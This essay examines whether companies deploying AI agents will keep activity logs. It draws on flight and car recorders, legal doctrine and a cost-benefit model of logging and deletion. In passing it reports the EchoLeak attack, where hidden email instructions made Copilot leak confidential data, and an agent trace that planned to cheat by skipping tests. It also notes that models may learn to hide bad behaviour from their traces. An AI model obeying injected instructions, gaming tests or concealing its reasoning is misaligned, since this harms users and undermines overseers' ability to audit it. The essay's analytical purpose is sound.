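# Who will want AI agents to keep incriminating logs, and why

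## Flight recorders, car recorders and the logs of AI agents

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a language model, that carries out tasks by acting on other systems, such as by sending email, querying databases, editing files or placing orders. Its activity log is the record of its inputs, outputs, tool calls and approvals. When something goes wrong, the log can be evidence for or against the deployer (the company or person that put the agent to work), and the deployer often decides how much to log and how long to keep it. The same conflict arose over recorders in aircraft, cars and trucks.

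Suppose a scheduled job starts a furniture maker's purchasing agent at two in the morning. The agent finds a clause in the contract for steel brackets that ties the price to a market index. It calculates that the price should drop from $3.60 to $3.10 per bracket, emails the supplier the new price, and orders 40,000 brackets. The supplier's system accepts automatically. Two weeks later, the supplier objects that the clause allows no change before January and demands the $20,000 difference. The furniture maker's purchasing manager replies that she never authorised a new price.

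A full activity log would bear on nearly every point in the quarrel.

| Item in the log | What it would hold here | Disputed fact |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The standing order to keep bracket costs in line with the contract | Whether anyone asked for a new price |
| Retrieved text | The contract clause and the index page, as the agent received them | Whether the price came from the real clause, an old copy or text that an outsider planted |
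| Tool calls with arguments | The full email; the quantity and unit price in the order | What the buyer offered |
| Tool results | The supplier's automatic acceptance, or an error message | Whether the supplier accepted, and when |
| Model version and settings | The versions in force that night | Whether a recent update changed the agent's behaviour |
| Approvals | The approver's name, the time and the exact terms on the screen | Whether the manager agreed to this price or only to routine orders |
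| Reasoning trace | The text the model wrote while working out the price | How the agent arrived at $3.10 (a clue, not proof) |

Some AI agents already keep detailed logs. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, writes each tool call to a session file with the tool's name, an identifier and the arguments. A later entry with the same identifier records the output, an error flag and a timestamp, according to *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026). OpenClaw also keeps a run history for scheduled jobs, so an investigator can identify actions that did not immediately follow a user request. Its ordinary log files list tool calls too, and a call that appears there but not in the session file may mean that somebody tampered with the session file.

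Disputes depend on the arguments and results of an agent's calls, which are easy to leave out of a log. *Auditable Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that calls a database while its log omits both the query and the returned data. The action is then covered but not recoverable. The paper scores these two properties separately, using an action coverage rate for whether relevant actions appear in the record and record fidelity for whether enough fields survive to reconstruct them. A log with the entries "email sent, 02:14" and "order placed, 02:15" would score well on coverage but would not show what price the furniture maker offered. Such a log is degraded, meaning that it exists but lacks the information needed to answer the questions a dispute would raise.

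A log by itself cannot prove that it is complete, either. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) requires a claim that the log contains all of an agent's external actions to be backed by a match, in both directions, between the log and an independent record that every relevant action must reach. That record might be the company's mail server for the email and the supplier's order system for the order. For approvals, a standard from the software security group OWASP calls for recording the approver's identity, the time, the parameters of the action and the outcome. *Agentic process evidence* (2026), which quotes that standard, found no set format for an agent's session log in the laws and standards it reviewed.

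### What an investigator needs

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives the fullest account of what to keep, using a method borrowed from accident investigation in fields such as aviation. It sorts the causes of an incident into three groups. System factors come from how the developer, the company that builds the model or agent, trained and assembled it. They include the scaffolding, which is the code that connects the model to its tools. Contextual factors come from the task, the tools and the information available to the agent. Cognitive errors are visible failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly, and the paper uses the term without assuming that an agent has a human-like mind.

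In the bracket case, the scaffolding might have cut off the contract before the page with the January date, the document store might have served last year's contract, or the agent might have had the right page and misread it. Each of these failures would produce the same wrong price, but each needs a different fix, and a different party should probably pay for it.

To tell such causes apart, Ezell and colleagues want activity logs, documentation of the system (with access to the system itself where the harm is serious enough), and details of the tools. A published incident report can include a redacted log, but developers and deployers should by default store complete inputs and outputs for the model and every other component, with timestamps and identifiers. They should also keep a history of changes to the system and record the state of each tool before, during and after the agent used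 it. Even complete logs can omit relevant facts. For example, if an agent works through a browser and its log consists of snapshots, the log may not show whether the user or the agent accepted a data policy in an earlier session.

The authors tried the framework on EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. They could tell from public advisories that the filters had failed, but they would have needed the logs and reasoning traces to tell whether the model mistook the hidden text for a user's request or recognised it as malicious and complied anyway.

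In one evaluation, an OpenAI agent's trace plainly described its plan to cheat by skipping tests. But Ezell and colleagues also cite evidence that a trace does not always match the reasoning that produced the action, and that penalising a model for what it writes there can teach it to hide bad behaviour. If the purchasing agent wrote "the clause permits this", that would be some evidence of why it changed the price, but weaker evidence than the same words from a human buyer under oath.

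How long to store all this depends on cost and privacy as well as safety. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs for a default period, and longer if an investigation requires it. When they wrote, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI both offered approved customers zero data retention, under which the provider does not store prompts and outputs after processing, with some exceptions. If the bracket supplier had complained after six weeks, a provider with a 30-day default would already have deleted its records.

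### Three recorders in transport

A flight data recorder is a crash-protected device that stores an aircraft's instrument readings and control inputs. The US rule for airliners, *Digital flight data recorders for transport category airplanes* in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), lists 88 quantities to be recorded on aircraft built after August 2002, including airspeed, engine thrust and autopilot status. The pilot's control inputs and the positions of the control surfaces are recorded separately, so an investigator can compare what the pilot asked for with what the aircraft did. A tool call and its result in an agent's log can be compared in the same way. The recorder runs from the start of the takeoff roll to the end of the landing roll, and the airline must keep the data from the last 25 hours of operation.

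The cockpit voice recorder stores sound. It takes its signals from the pilots' headsets and from a microphone in the cockpit, as SKYbrary's *Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR)* describes, and so picks up conversation and radio traffic along with engine noise, alarms and the click of switches. It starts when the aircraft powers up and stops when the aircraft powers down or someone deactivates it. Once full, it records over the oldest sound. The US minimum has been two hours, and the FAA's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026) raises it to 25 for newly built aircraft, in stages. (The FAA is the US aviation regulator.)

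Two hours of cockpit audio was often too little. In July 2017 an Air Canada jet lined up with a taxiway at San Francisco and flew over two aircraft waiting there. By the time airline officials learned how serious the event was, newer audio had overwritten the recording of the approach, so investigators never heard what the crew had said.

The event data recorder in a car keeps far less. It stores a few seconds of vehicle data around a crash, with no audio or video. Under *Event Data Recorders* (2023), the federal standard from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, the car holds readings in temporary memory and continuously overwrites them. It saves them only if its speed changes by at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds, or if an airbag or similar restraint fires. The saved data includes speed, accelerator and brake readings from the five seconds before the crash, taken twice a second, and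 whether the driver wore a seat belt. The recorder permanently locks data from a crash that fires an airbag, but a later event may overwrite data from a lesser one. NHTSA has since lengthened the pre-crash window to 20 seconds, with ten readings a second. *Event Data Recorders* (2026) phases in that change for most manufacturers between September 2028 and September 2031. The standard applies only to cars that have a recorder, and no federal rule requires manufacturers to fit one.

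Of the three designs, the car's is the worst model for an agent, because it saves data only when a jolt triggers it. On the night of the bracket order every call succeeded, so a log that worked this way would be empty. The harm came to light two weeks later, when the supplier complained. A cockpit recorder's loop keeps the record for longer, but it too would overwrite the record if nobody yet knew there was anything to save.

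### Who owns a record, and whose conduct it shows

People who ask who "owns" a recording may have any of three things in mind.

The US *Driver Privacy Act of 2015* made the data in a car's event data recorder the property of the car's owner, or of the lessee if the car is leased. Other people may access it only in certain cases, according to a summary on the legal news site JD Supra.

Physical custody is separate from ownership. A car's recorder goes wherever the wreck goes, which may be a tow yard. For airliners, the rule on flight data recorders covers custody but not ownership. After a serious accident, the airline must remove the recorder and keep the data for at least 60 days, or longer if the authorities ask.

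Even an owner who has the car at hand needs special equipment to read its recorder. NHTSA requires each manufacturer to ensure that a suitable tool is on sale, and police forces and others who have one can read any car recorder they can reach. Cockpit recordings go to a laboratory of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, to be read.

With an agent, owning the data, holding the log and being able to interpret it can easily fall to different parties. The furniture maker may own its data under its contract with the agent's developer, while the log is stored on the developer's servers and is full of version numbers that only the developer's engineers can interpret. The supplier has none of the three. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) proposes giving each party its own view of the record. An outsider like the supplier would see only the action that involved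 it, the claimed basis for that action, the responsible provider and the available remedy.

To predict who will object to a log, it also helps to distinguish its keeper from the person recorded. The keeper controls whether a record is made, stored and deleted. The person recorded is the pilot, driver or employee whose conduct it shows. On an airliner, the airline is the keeper, within limits set by the regulator, and the pilots are the persons recorded. However, a crew that deactivates the voice recorder after landing to preserve the recording briefly takes on part of the keeper's role. The driver of a private car may own it but never have chosen to have a recorder, because the manufacturer made that choice.

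An agent's log mostly describes the acts of software, which has no career to lose. But it also records the people around the agent, such as the manager who clicked "approve", the colleague who wrote the standing order, and the supplier's clerk whose emails the agent read.

### Four legal terms

If the supplier sues, the case will reach discovery, the stage when each side can demand relevant records from the other. The supplier can ask for the agent's log, and the furniture maker will generally have to produce it, whichever side it helps.

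Spoliation is the loss or destruction of evidence that a party had a duty to preserve. In American courts that duty usually begins once a lawsuit is reasonably foreseeable. So routine deletion the week after the order would probably be harmless, but it might not be after the supplier's complaint.

An adverse inference is a court's conclusion that a missing record would have hurt the party that should have kept it. The court might assume, for instance, that a lost log showed no approval. Courts do not draw this inference every time a record is missing.

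An evidentiary privilege keeps certain records out of a lawsuit even if they are relevant. Attorney-client privilege, for example, protects confidential legal advice. A purchasing log is an ordinary business record and has no such protection by default.

### What deployers might do

There are four views of how companies that deploy agents will handle logs. The most hopeful is that they will keep full logs voluntarily, because records more often clear than convict whoever keeps them. A darker view is that the firms and the people recorded will resist logging because it can incriminate them. Companies may also keep logs but let them degrade until they can settle little. The last view is that full logs will survive where the law restricts what anyone may do with them.

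These views differ on four questions. The first is who holds the log, since a deployer cannot quietly delete entries from a record that someone else holds. The second is who pays when an agent causes harm, because a company that must pay whether or not it was at fault has less to fear from proof of fault. The third is how courts use a log, and whether it more often helps or hurts the company that kept it. The fourth is how heavily a court, an insurer, a regulator or a customer might penalize a company for having no log.

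## When keeping a record pays: a model with numbers

A company that keeps a log of its agents' actions will win some disputes because of it and lose others, and it pays for the log either way. As a formula, the keeper's yearly gain from recording is:

N(q − p)L − hL + B − C

N is the number of disputes that would arise in a year with or without a record, and L is what the keeper loses in each one that goes against it. The chance that a court holds the keeper liable is q without a record and p with one, so the evidence saves the keeper N(q − p)L (or costs it money, if p is higher than q). h is the number of successful claims that arise only because the record exists. B is the operating benefit of having the record, and C is the cost of making, storing and protecting it.

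The same log can lower one party's p and raise another's. *Acting with AI* (2026), which treats the log as the main evidence in such cases, discusses an agent that made a five-figure commitment after a general request to arrange speaking access or meetings. The user's liability depends on whether the user controlled or knowingly approved the means. A log showing that the user made only the general request would therefore help the user. If the log also showed that the agent could negotiate without a spending cap or confirmation step, the deployer or developer might have to pay.

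As an example of h, suppose the furniture maker's log came out in the lawsuit over brackets and showed that the agent had also cut the price of screws without authority. The screw supplier, who had never noticed, might now sue. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes how companies already worry about this in cyber insurance and bury forensic findings to avoid creating evidence of negligence. According to the paper, there is no reason to think AI will be immune.

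B is easy to underrate. Jennings (2024), in *Criminal Recordkeeping*, argues that people who run illegal businesses write down evidence against themselves because nobody can manage a complex, long-lived business without information about its operations and obligations. One drug-selling gang kept accounts to run its daily business and to report to its own higher-ups. If B can outweigh the risk of prison, it can presumably outweigh some civil claims. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) points out that companies that provide tools to agents can study logs to find and prevent abuse. A log can also be worth having even if it doesn't improve the agent. In tests reported in *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026), the component that kept proof of the agent's actions had no effect on any measured outcome. The paper still expects a licensed firm to value that component most, because it must be able to demonstrate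 its oversight.

### Three cases

These figures are invented for illustration. In every case, the company has ten disputes a year (N = 10) with $1m at stake in each (L = $1m). The log brings $0.2m in operating benefit (B) and costs $0.1m (C).

| Case | q | p | h | Saved in disputes | Lost to extra claims | B − C | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The log often clears the company | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1 | $2.0m | $1.0m | $0.1m | $1.1m |
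| 2. The log seldom clears it | 0.5 | 0.45 | 2 | $0.5m | $2.0m | $0.1m | −$1.4m |
| 3. As case 2, but a legal rule penalises a missing record | 0.8 | 0.45 | 2 | $3.5m | $2.0m | $0.1m | $1.6m |

The log in case 2 still helps in the disputes that would have happened anyway, but it loses money overall because the two extra claims cost four times what the evidence saves.

The agent and its log are the same in cases 2 and 3. The company starts logging in case 3 because having no log now costs more, and it would do so for any q above 0.64. Actual rules penalise a missing record much less uniformly than the rule in this model, and liability that does not depend on fault would bring p and q closer together.

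The size of the disputes matters as much as the odds. If every dispute in case 2 were the size of the bracket quarrel, $20,000, the legal terms would cost the company $30,000 a year and the log would still leave it $70,000 better off. The gain disappears once L reaches about $67,000. So, on these odds, companies whose agents make small mistakes would keep logs for their own convenience, while companies whose agents can do expensive harm would be reluctant to keep them.

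### Why silence might look like guilt

A legal rule raised q in case 3, but two economists gave reasons in 1981 to think q might rise without one.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller of apples in closed boxes. Buyers know that a box holds between zero and 100 apples, that the seller knows the exact number, and that he cannot lie about it, though he may keep quiet or be vague. If he says nothing, a sensible buyer concludes that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said "at least three". By the same reasoning, "at least six" must mean exactly six. Since vagueness earns the seller nothing, he states the true number.

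Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) proves a similar result for a salesman who has several pieces of data and can conceal any of them but cannot misreport them. The buyer assumes that whatever the salesman withholds is bad, so the salesman does best by disclosing everything relevant.

To apply the argument to logs, suppose that five companies' agents are at fault in 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of disputes, and that a log would reveal fault accurately. Courts and customers assume the average, 50%, about any company without a log. The two best companies start logging because a log makes them look better. The average among the other three is now 70%, so the 50% company starts logging too. That raises the average to 80%, and the 70% company joins. Only the worst company still has no log, so courts and customers can infer that its agents are at fault in 90% of disputes. For a company without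 a log, q has risen from 0.5 to 0.9 with no change in the law.

This depends on several premises, most of which fit agents' logs poorly. If they held, it would be very good news for anyone who wants agents to keep logs.

First, recording has to be cheap. Suppose that having a log costs each of the five companies as much as a 15-point rise in its chance of liability. The 70% company would then gain only ten points by joining, less than the cost of the log, so it stays out and the process stops with two companies silent. Storage alone would rarely cost that much, but the extra claims in h also count toward the cost. Grossman says that his theorem fails when disclosure is costly.

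Outsiders must also be able to tell when someone is withholding information. Milgrom assumes that the buyer can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know," and he calls this assumption extreme. Outsiders can verify very little about what an agent's deployer records. In one of the uncontrolled runs in *Intent Drift at SME Scale*, the agent assembled and discarded 219 ineligible contacts, and the only trace was a transcript that nobody kept. A regulator who asked what the agent had done would have received a folder of sent emails. The regulator could not have known that anything was missing, and so would have had no reason to be suspicious.

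The apple seller knows what is in the box when he decides whether to speak, but a company usually decides whether to log before its agent has done anything, and it may have no idea how the agent will behave. It might not log because it wants to save money or because nobody thought about it, so a fair-minded court would not treat the lack of a log as an admission of guilt.

Volume is also a problem, because an agent's log may run to many thousands of entries. Milgrom shows that if the buyer can take in only a limited number of facts, the salesman can present just the most favourable ones. Grossman describes a related problem with broad disclosure laws, in which sellers who fear that buyers will sue and search their records disclose so much that buyers can no longer judge quality from it.

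When a seller cannot prove quality directly, Grossman's substitute is a full warranty. A deployer with no convincing log could promise to reimburse suppliers for any order that its agent places without authority. A deployer that offered less would look as if it expected trouble. The warranty works only if the bad outcome is easy to observe and the supplier cannot cause it. This is plausible for a wrong price but less so for bad advice.

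### The value of being able to delete

Another weakness of the disclosure argument is that a company can record everything, learn what it wants to know, and then delete the records. American law mostly allows this if the company deletes them before its duty to preserve evidence begins. *The Duty to Preserve Evidence* notes that a statute, a regulation or the company's own promise can make that duty begin earlier.

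We can use case 2 to see what deletion could be worth if we assume that the average of p = 0.45 comes from two kinds of dispute. In five of the ten disputes, the log lowers the chance of liability to 0.1, while in the other five it raises the chance to 0.8. We also assume that the company gets the full operating benefit of a log before deleting it, and that courts treat a deleted log like one that never existed.

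| What the company does | Yearly gain compared with never recording |
|---|---|
| Records and keeps everything | −$1.4m |
| Records, then deletes everything before any dispute | $0.1m |
| Records, then deletes only what would hurt it | $2.1m |

The freedom to delete selectively is worth $3.5m a year to this company compared with having to keep everything. If courts responded by assuming the worst about each missing log, the chance of liability in those five disputes would go back up to 0.8. The company would still be $0.6m better off, because the deletions also removed the evidence behind the two extra claims, so nobody brings those claims and no court can draw an inference from the missing logs.

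Selective deletion is harder than the table suggests. *Evidence Tampering* (Sanchirico 2004) argues that the main obstacle is that a company can seldom tell in advance which records will hurt it. A manufacturer does not know who will sue or how they will choose to prove their case. As a trial approaches, the company can better predict which records matter and is more tempted to destroy them, but the law also concentrates its penalties on that period. AI agents may weaken this protection, because a company could have a language model read each day's logs for signs of trouble long before any outsider had noticed a problem.

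Deleting also carries risks. Jennings describes a man running a Ponzi scheme who was ordered to surrender his computer and ran software to wipe it. The software left traces, and the deletion lengthened his sentence. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen won its appeal against a conviction for destroying documents about its client Enron, but by then the firm had collapsed. *Record Retention and Preservation Measures* warns that even businesses that delete records under ordinary retention policies may be surprised to face penalties for lost evidence.

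For a cautious company, the realistic choice is often the middle row, a short retention period that applies to everything. This keeps most of B and removes the legal terms, both good and bad.

### The company's gain and society's gain

Much of the money in the formula is simply transferred from one party to another. Sockwell (2014) points out in *Deterring Discovery-Driven Data Deletion* that if a company avoids a $1m settlement by deleting an email, some plaintiff loses the same $1m. Without these transfers, case 2 leaves only B − C, a gain of $0.1m. It is in the company's interest to avoid a log that would cost it $1.4m, but society loses that $0.1m gain.

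Sockwell describes an executive who decides that old emails are useful enough to justify the cost of storing them, then deletes them when she remembers that anyone who sues the company could obtain them. He compares discovery to a tax so high that people give up the taxed activity and the government collects nothing, since plaintiffs gain nothing from a right to read deleted emails. When records were kept in filing cabinets, the cost of storage usually determined whether companies kept them. Storage is now so cheap that the cost of litigation matters much more. An agent's log is about as cheap to store as an email archive, so the cost of litigation should matter more there too.

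But a payout is more than a transfer, because one of the main reasons courts order payouts is to discourage harm. Sanchirico argues that scholars should think of trials less as a way to find out what happened and more as a way to influence what people do next. Suppose the prospect of a revealing log made the company in case 2 more careful, preventing one of the ten $1m harms each year. Leaving aside what the extra care costs, society would gain $1.1m from the log. The company would still lose $0.95m, even with one fewer dispute. This is the strongest economic case for not letting the keeper decide whether to keep a log.

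The law should not necessarily punish every deletion as hard as it can, because courts have to find out what somebody destroyed and why. Sanchirico cites a 23-day hearing, with 3,000 pages of transcript, on whether a party knew that its destroyed documents were relevant. He also argues that each further increase in enforcement does less to improve everyday behaviour, so a moderate level may be about right.

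Companies can also record too much. Parchomovsky and Stein (2010), in *The Distortionary Effect of Evidence on Primary Behavior*, describe doctors who order unnecessary and even harmful examinations to create a record of diligence. They grant that such evidence makes courts more accurate, sometimes by enough to justify the waste. A company using AI agents might similarly make a manager click "approve" two hundred times a day so that the log shows human oversight. In case 3 the company would keep logging even if C rose to $1.5m, when the log would cost $1.3m more than its operating benefit. Only better behaviour or more accurate verdicts could make up the difference for society.

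### When the person recorded bears the loss

All of this assumes that the keeper pays when a dispute goes badly. Often somebody else pays at least part, such as an employee who loses her job over what the log shows. If s is the share of the loss that falls on the keeper, the keeper's gain becomes:

s[N(q − p)L − hL] + B − C

With s = 0, the legal terms drop out and the keeper gains $0.1m in all three cases, so it always records. Even in case 2, it will record as long as it bears less than about 7% of the loss. The people recorded bear the rest and get none of the operating benefit. With s = 0, they would together lose $1.5m a year in case 2 but gain $1m in case 1, where they ought to welcome the log.

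They might object even then, because the formula uses averages. A company with ten disputes a year can offset a bad result with several good ones, but an employee has only one career, so she could reasonably refuse a recorder that would clear her nine times out of ten.

Employees who cannot stop the recording can still keep things out of it. Jennings notes that staff who know their employer records every message may have to conspire through recorded channels if they cannot meet in person, and that this ought to deter them. But he also quotes the then chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, who said in 2023 that its investigations had found widespread use of personal devices for business at financial firms. A purchasing manager who feared the agent's log could settle prices by phone and give the agent only the vaguest instructions. The log would then also be less useful for running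 the business. If that halved B in this example, the keeper would no longer gain anything from recording.

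## The view that operators will keep logs because records usually clear them

The most hopeful of the four views is that most companies resemble case 1, in which the log clears the company that keeps it often enough to be worth keeping. The best evidence for this view is the event data recorder in cars. Manufacturers were installing recorders three decades before any federal rule dealt with them. By 2017 nearly every new car in the United States had one, although American law has never required it.

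### From the airbag module to almost every new car

The car recorder began as a by-product of the airbag. An airbag system has to measure how hard the car is hitting something, and storing that measurement is easy. General Motors (GM) introduced airbags in some 1974 models. The system used a set of fuses to record whether it had given the command to deploy, and it also kept a rough count of how long the car had run with its airbag warning lamp lit.

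*Recording Automotive Crash Event Data*, a 1999 paper by Chidester, Hinch and colleagues from GM and the regulator NHTSA, describes how GM's crash recorders came to store more data. In 1990 GM added sensor timings and fault codes. In 1994 it added the change in the car's speed during the crash and whether the driver wore a seat belt. GM began to store speed, engine speed, throttle and braking for the five seconds before impact only in some 1999 models, 25 years after the first recorders. These readings matter most in a dispute over who caused a crash. Data from the earlier recorders showed how the airbag had performed but gave a court very little evidence about the driver.

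NHTSA mostly followed the industry. In the late 1990s it turned down two petitions to require recorders because manufacturers were already moving toward installing them. In 2006 it issued Part 563, the rule on what a recorder must store if a car has one. In 2012 it proposed making recorders compulsory, but it dropped the proposal in 2019.

| NHTSA's decision | Share of new cars with a recorder |
|---|---|
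| 2006: regulates the content of recorders but does not require them | About 64% (model year 2005) |
| 2012: proposes to require them | About 92% (model year 2010) |
| 2019: withdraws the proposal | 99.6% (model year 2017) |

The first share comes from The Auto Channel's *US Rules Car Makers Must Disclose Black Box' To Vehicle Buyers* (2006) and the other two from NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Event Data Recorders* (2019). The growth between those dates was probably larger than it looks, because the 92% includes cars with any recording ability, while the 99.6% includes only cars whose recorders meet the federal standard.

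Part 563 does not require cars to have event data recorders, though it is detailed enough to be mistaken for a mandate. The European Union does require them, in new models from July 2022 and in all new cars from July 2024.

The American result may not have been entirely voluntary. In 2006 NHTSA wrote that it would reconsider a mandate if the trend slowed or reversed, and from 2012 the manufacturers of the remaining 8% faced a formal proposal for one. NHTSA expected them to hold out unless forced. Nearly all of them installed recorders while the proposal was pending, either because NHTSA had misjudged them or because they expected the mandate to pass. The rise from nothing to 64% is therefore better evidence for the hopeful view than the last few percentage points.

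Manufacturers were also more willing to support recorders than to be held accountable for them. In their comments on the 2012 proposal, they backed a requirement in principle but opposed making it a federal safety standard. The Congressional Research Service's *"Black Boxes" in Passenger Vehicles* (2014) explains that such a standard would have let NHTSA seek civil penalties for a missing or faulty recorder. Insurance Journal's *Safety Agency Pulls Obama Proposal to Require Event Data Recorders in Cars* (2019) reports that when NHTSA withdrew the proposal, the director of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, objected that the need for uniform crash data was growing with every new generation of safety technology.

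Manufacturers that install recorders by choice can threaten to stop. NHTSA (2024) lengthened the pre-crash recording to 20 seconds, originally for cars built from September 2027. A government study had found that five seconds was often too short to capture what a driver did at an intersection, such as rolling through a stop sign. The industry's trade association replied that manufacturers might disable recorders they could not redesign in time. In May 2026 NHTSA adopted the later, phased schedule that now applies, and gave this risk as one of its reasons. NHTSA estimates that the upgrade costs between $0.87 and $2.20 per car.

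### Why manufacturers fitted them unasked

The first reason is that the data helped engineers build better airbags. Some early airbags with electronic sensors went off for no apparent reason, in cars with little or no damage. The incidents had no clear link to season, region or mileage, and only a weak one to gravel roads. When engineers downloaded the recorders, they found that the airbags had fired on the system's command. The car's speed had changed by less than 7 mph, typically within a fiftieth of a second, whereas in an ordinary crash that fires an airbag it usually changes by at least 12 mph over roughly a tenth of a second. Using laboratory tests and simulations, the engineers traced the pattern to small stones striking the underside of the car, and they made the sensor less sensitive to them. Chidester and colleagues also report that crash recorders GM put in 70 Indy racing cars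 in 1992 led to a new shock absorber for rear impacts.

This is the operating benefit B from the formula, and the cost C was tiny. GM's 1999 module had 512 bytes of permanent memory and saved space by storing changes in speed instead of raw deceleration.

The other reason was legal. Chidester and colleagues list "alleged defects & litigation" among the uses of recorder data, giving unintended acceleration as an example. They also tabulate nine crashes NHTSA had investigated. In one, a Saturn driver said the seat belt had been fastened, but there was no physical sign of it and the recorder indicated that it had not been.

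Audi had to defend itself without such a record in the 1980s, when owners of its 5000 model complained that the car accelerated by itself. The National Academies' *The Safety Promise and Challenge of Automotive Electronics* reports 556 complaints per 100,000 cars, against an average of 28 across all makes, and notes that a 1986 television broadcast had portrayed the car as out of control. Government investigators found no combination of faults that would open the throttle and disable the brakes at the same time without leaving a trace. They concluded that drivers must have pressed the wrong pedal, perhaps because the pedal layout was unfamiliar or a surging engine had startled them. This was a reasonable inference, but it is hard to persuade a driver who is sure she was braking just by ruling out other explanations.

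Even an official investigation can take a long time without a recording. In 2003 a man drove a car through a farmers' market in Santa Monica, killing ten people and injuring 63. The NTSB took 13 months to conclude that he had accelerated when he meant to brake (NHTSA 2011). It then recommended recorders in all new cars.

In these disputes the manufacturer decides whether the car has a recorder, but the recorder mostly shows what the driver did. If a driver blames the car and the record shows the driver was at fault, the manufacturer benefits and someone else bears the loss, so it is not surprising that manufacturers were willing to install recorders.

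Cameras in trucks and trains divide management and drivers in much the same way, since management buys the cameras and the drivers appear in the footage. In 2008, a train driver who had been texting caused a collision near Los Angeles that killed 25 people. The commuter railway Metrolink then installed cameras facing its drivers, and their union sued. Trucking companies that put cameras in the cab have met similar resistance. These cameras can record a whole shift, including conduct that caused no accident but could still get a driver fired. Management's readiness to install them is good evidence that companies expect to gain from records of their employees, but weaker evidence that they would welcome equally full records of themselves.

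### What car owners got from owning the data

NHTSA received more than 1,000 comments on its 2012 proposal on car recorders, over 950 of them from individuals, and most raised privacy concerns. Many commenters wrongly believed that the rule would make recorders track a car's location or its driver's behaviour all the time.

Legislators responded by making the car's owner the owner of the data. The Congressional Research Service counted 14 states with such laws by 2014, and JD Supra later counted 17 with recorder privacy laws. The Driver Privacy Act of 2015 extended ownership to the whole country. Owners could now refuse a stranger who wanted the data, but state laws generally let others get it with a court order, or for repairs, safety research or sending an ambulance.

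Car insurers can also get recorder data through their policies, which usually oblige the owner to cooperate when the insurer investigates a claim. That can include handing over the data, although some states forbid insurers to require it. Some policies transfer the data, or the whole car, to the insurer after a large claim. In 2010, NHTSA's inspectors usually had to deal with the driver, the insurer and the salvage yard, and sometimes the local police, to read Toyota recorders.

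Owners also needed a way to read the data in their recorders. For years most recorders used proprietary formats that only the manufacturer could download. *Utilizing Data from Automotive Event Data Recorders* (Correia, Iliadis and colleagues, 2001) reports that the first exception came in March 2000, when a company called Vetronix launched a tool for certain GM cars. By 2010 GM had licensed the parts maker Bosch to produce a reader that anyone could buy, and Ford and Chrysler described their data as equally accessible. Honda read its recorders itself, and only under a court order. The federal requirement to put reading tools on sale covered only cars built from September 2012.

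Before then, an owner with a claim against the manufacturer might have to ask the manufacturer to read the evidence. *Toyota secretive on 'black box' data* (Anderson and Robbins, 2010), an Associated Press investigation, describes a man in Kentucky who sued Toyota over the seat belt in his 2007 Prius and wanted the recorder data to support his case. Toyota refused, arguing that nobody could reliably validate the data and that an engineer would have to travel from New Jersey or California to retrieve it, at a cost of about $5,000. Legal ownership of the data would not have solved his problem, because he needed someone independent of Toyota to read it.

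### Toyota's closed recorders

The Prius case was part of a pattern that seems to contradict the view that operators will keep logs because records usually clear them. By early 2010 Toyota had recalled some eight million cars amid complaints that they accelerated on their own, and NHTSA had linked accelerator problems to 52 deaths. Recorder data might have settled many of the resulting lawsuits. Toyota had fitted recorders since 2001, but until March 2010 it had only one laptop in the United States that could read them. The company called the recorder experimental and unreliable for reconstructing accidents, and downloaded data only for the police, NHTSA or a court.

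Anderson and Robbins found lawsuits in which Toyota, when pressed for the data, either settled or handed over printouts with the key columns blank. After a 2008 Avalon crashed into a pond in Texas, killing four people, the printout listed the acceleration and braking data as "off". A lawyer in the case suggested that Toyota might have stopped recording it to avoid revealing it in court. Toyota declined to comment on that allegation. Other lawsuits accused the company of systematically withholding evidence, but no judge or jury had yet upheld the accusation.

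When NHTSA obtained its own readers, it found that the evidence mostly favoured Toyota, even though Toyota had not acted like a company with evidence in its favour. Between March and August 2010, NHTSA staff inspected 58 cars after drivers or others had reported unintended acceleration.

| NHTSA's finding | Cars |
|---|---|
| The driver pressed the accelerator instead of the brake, or both at once | 39 |
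| The incident was not unintended acceleration | 12 |
| A floor mat trapped the accelerator | 1 |
| No usable recorder data | 6 |

In 29 of the 39 wrong-pedal cases the recorder showed no braking, and in six more the driver braked only in the last second. One man in his thirties was pulling into a parking space when his 2009 Camry shot across the pavement and through the front of a hair salon. He said his foot had been on the brake. The recorder showed no braking. It showed that the accelerator was fully pressed one second before impact and that the car sped up from about 4 to 20 mph.

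The same kind of data supported the driver in the floor mat case. He said he had braked with both feet and steered his Lexus against a guardrail to slow it down. The recorder showed the brake on throughout, at speeds that began above 60 mph, while the accelerator barely moved from a high setting. Inspectors then found dirt marks on the carpet mat showing that an all-weather mat had been lying on top of it, where it could hold the accelerator down.

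These 58 cars are not a fair sample of the complaints. NHTSA chose cars that it could reach and whose recorders probably held data, which ruled out any car that had not hit something. Of 2,203 complaints about Toyotas with a suitable recorder, only 579 involved a crash. A driver who had stopped a runaway car without crashing would have had no recording to prove it. NHTSA's *Technical Assessment of Toyota Electronic Throttle Control (ETC) Systems* (2011) attributes the rare, prolonged incidents at high speed, which NHTSA considered the most dangerous, mainly to trapped pedals rather than driver error.

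A recorder also stores the electrical signal from the accelerator pedal, not the position of the driver's foot. If the pedal sensor had failed, the recorder might have stored the same false reading that opened the throttle. Because of this possibility, NHTSA tested recorders on a track, checked the circuits of a car whose accelerator reading had stayed suspiciously constant, and asked NASA to examine the electronics. NASA found no electronic cause of large throttle openings, though it said two faults might in theory combine to produce unintended acceleration. Similarly, when an agent's own software writes its log, a fault in that software could affect both what the agent does and what the log records.

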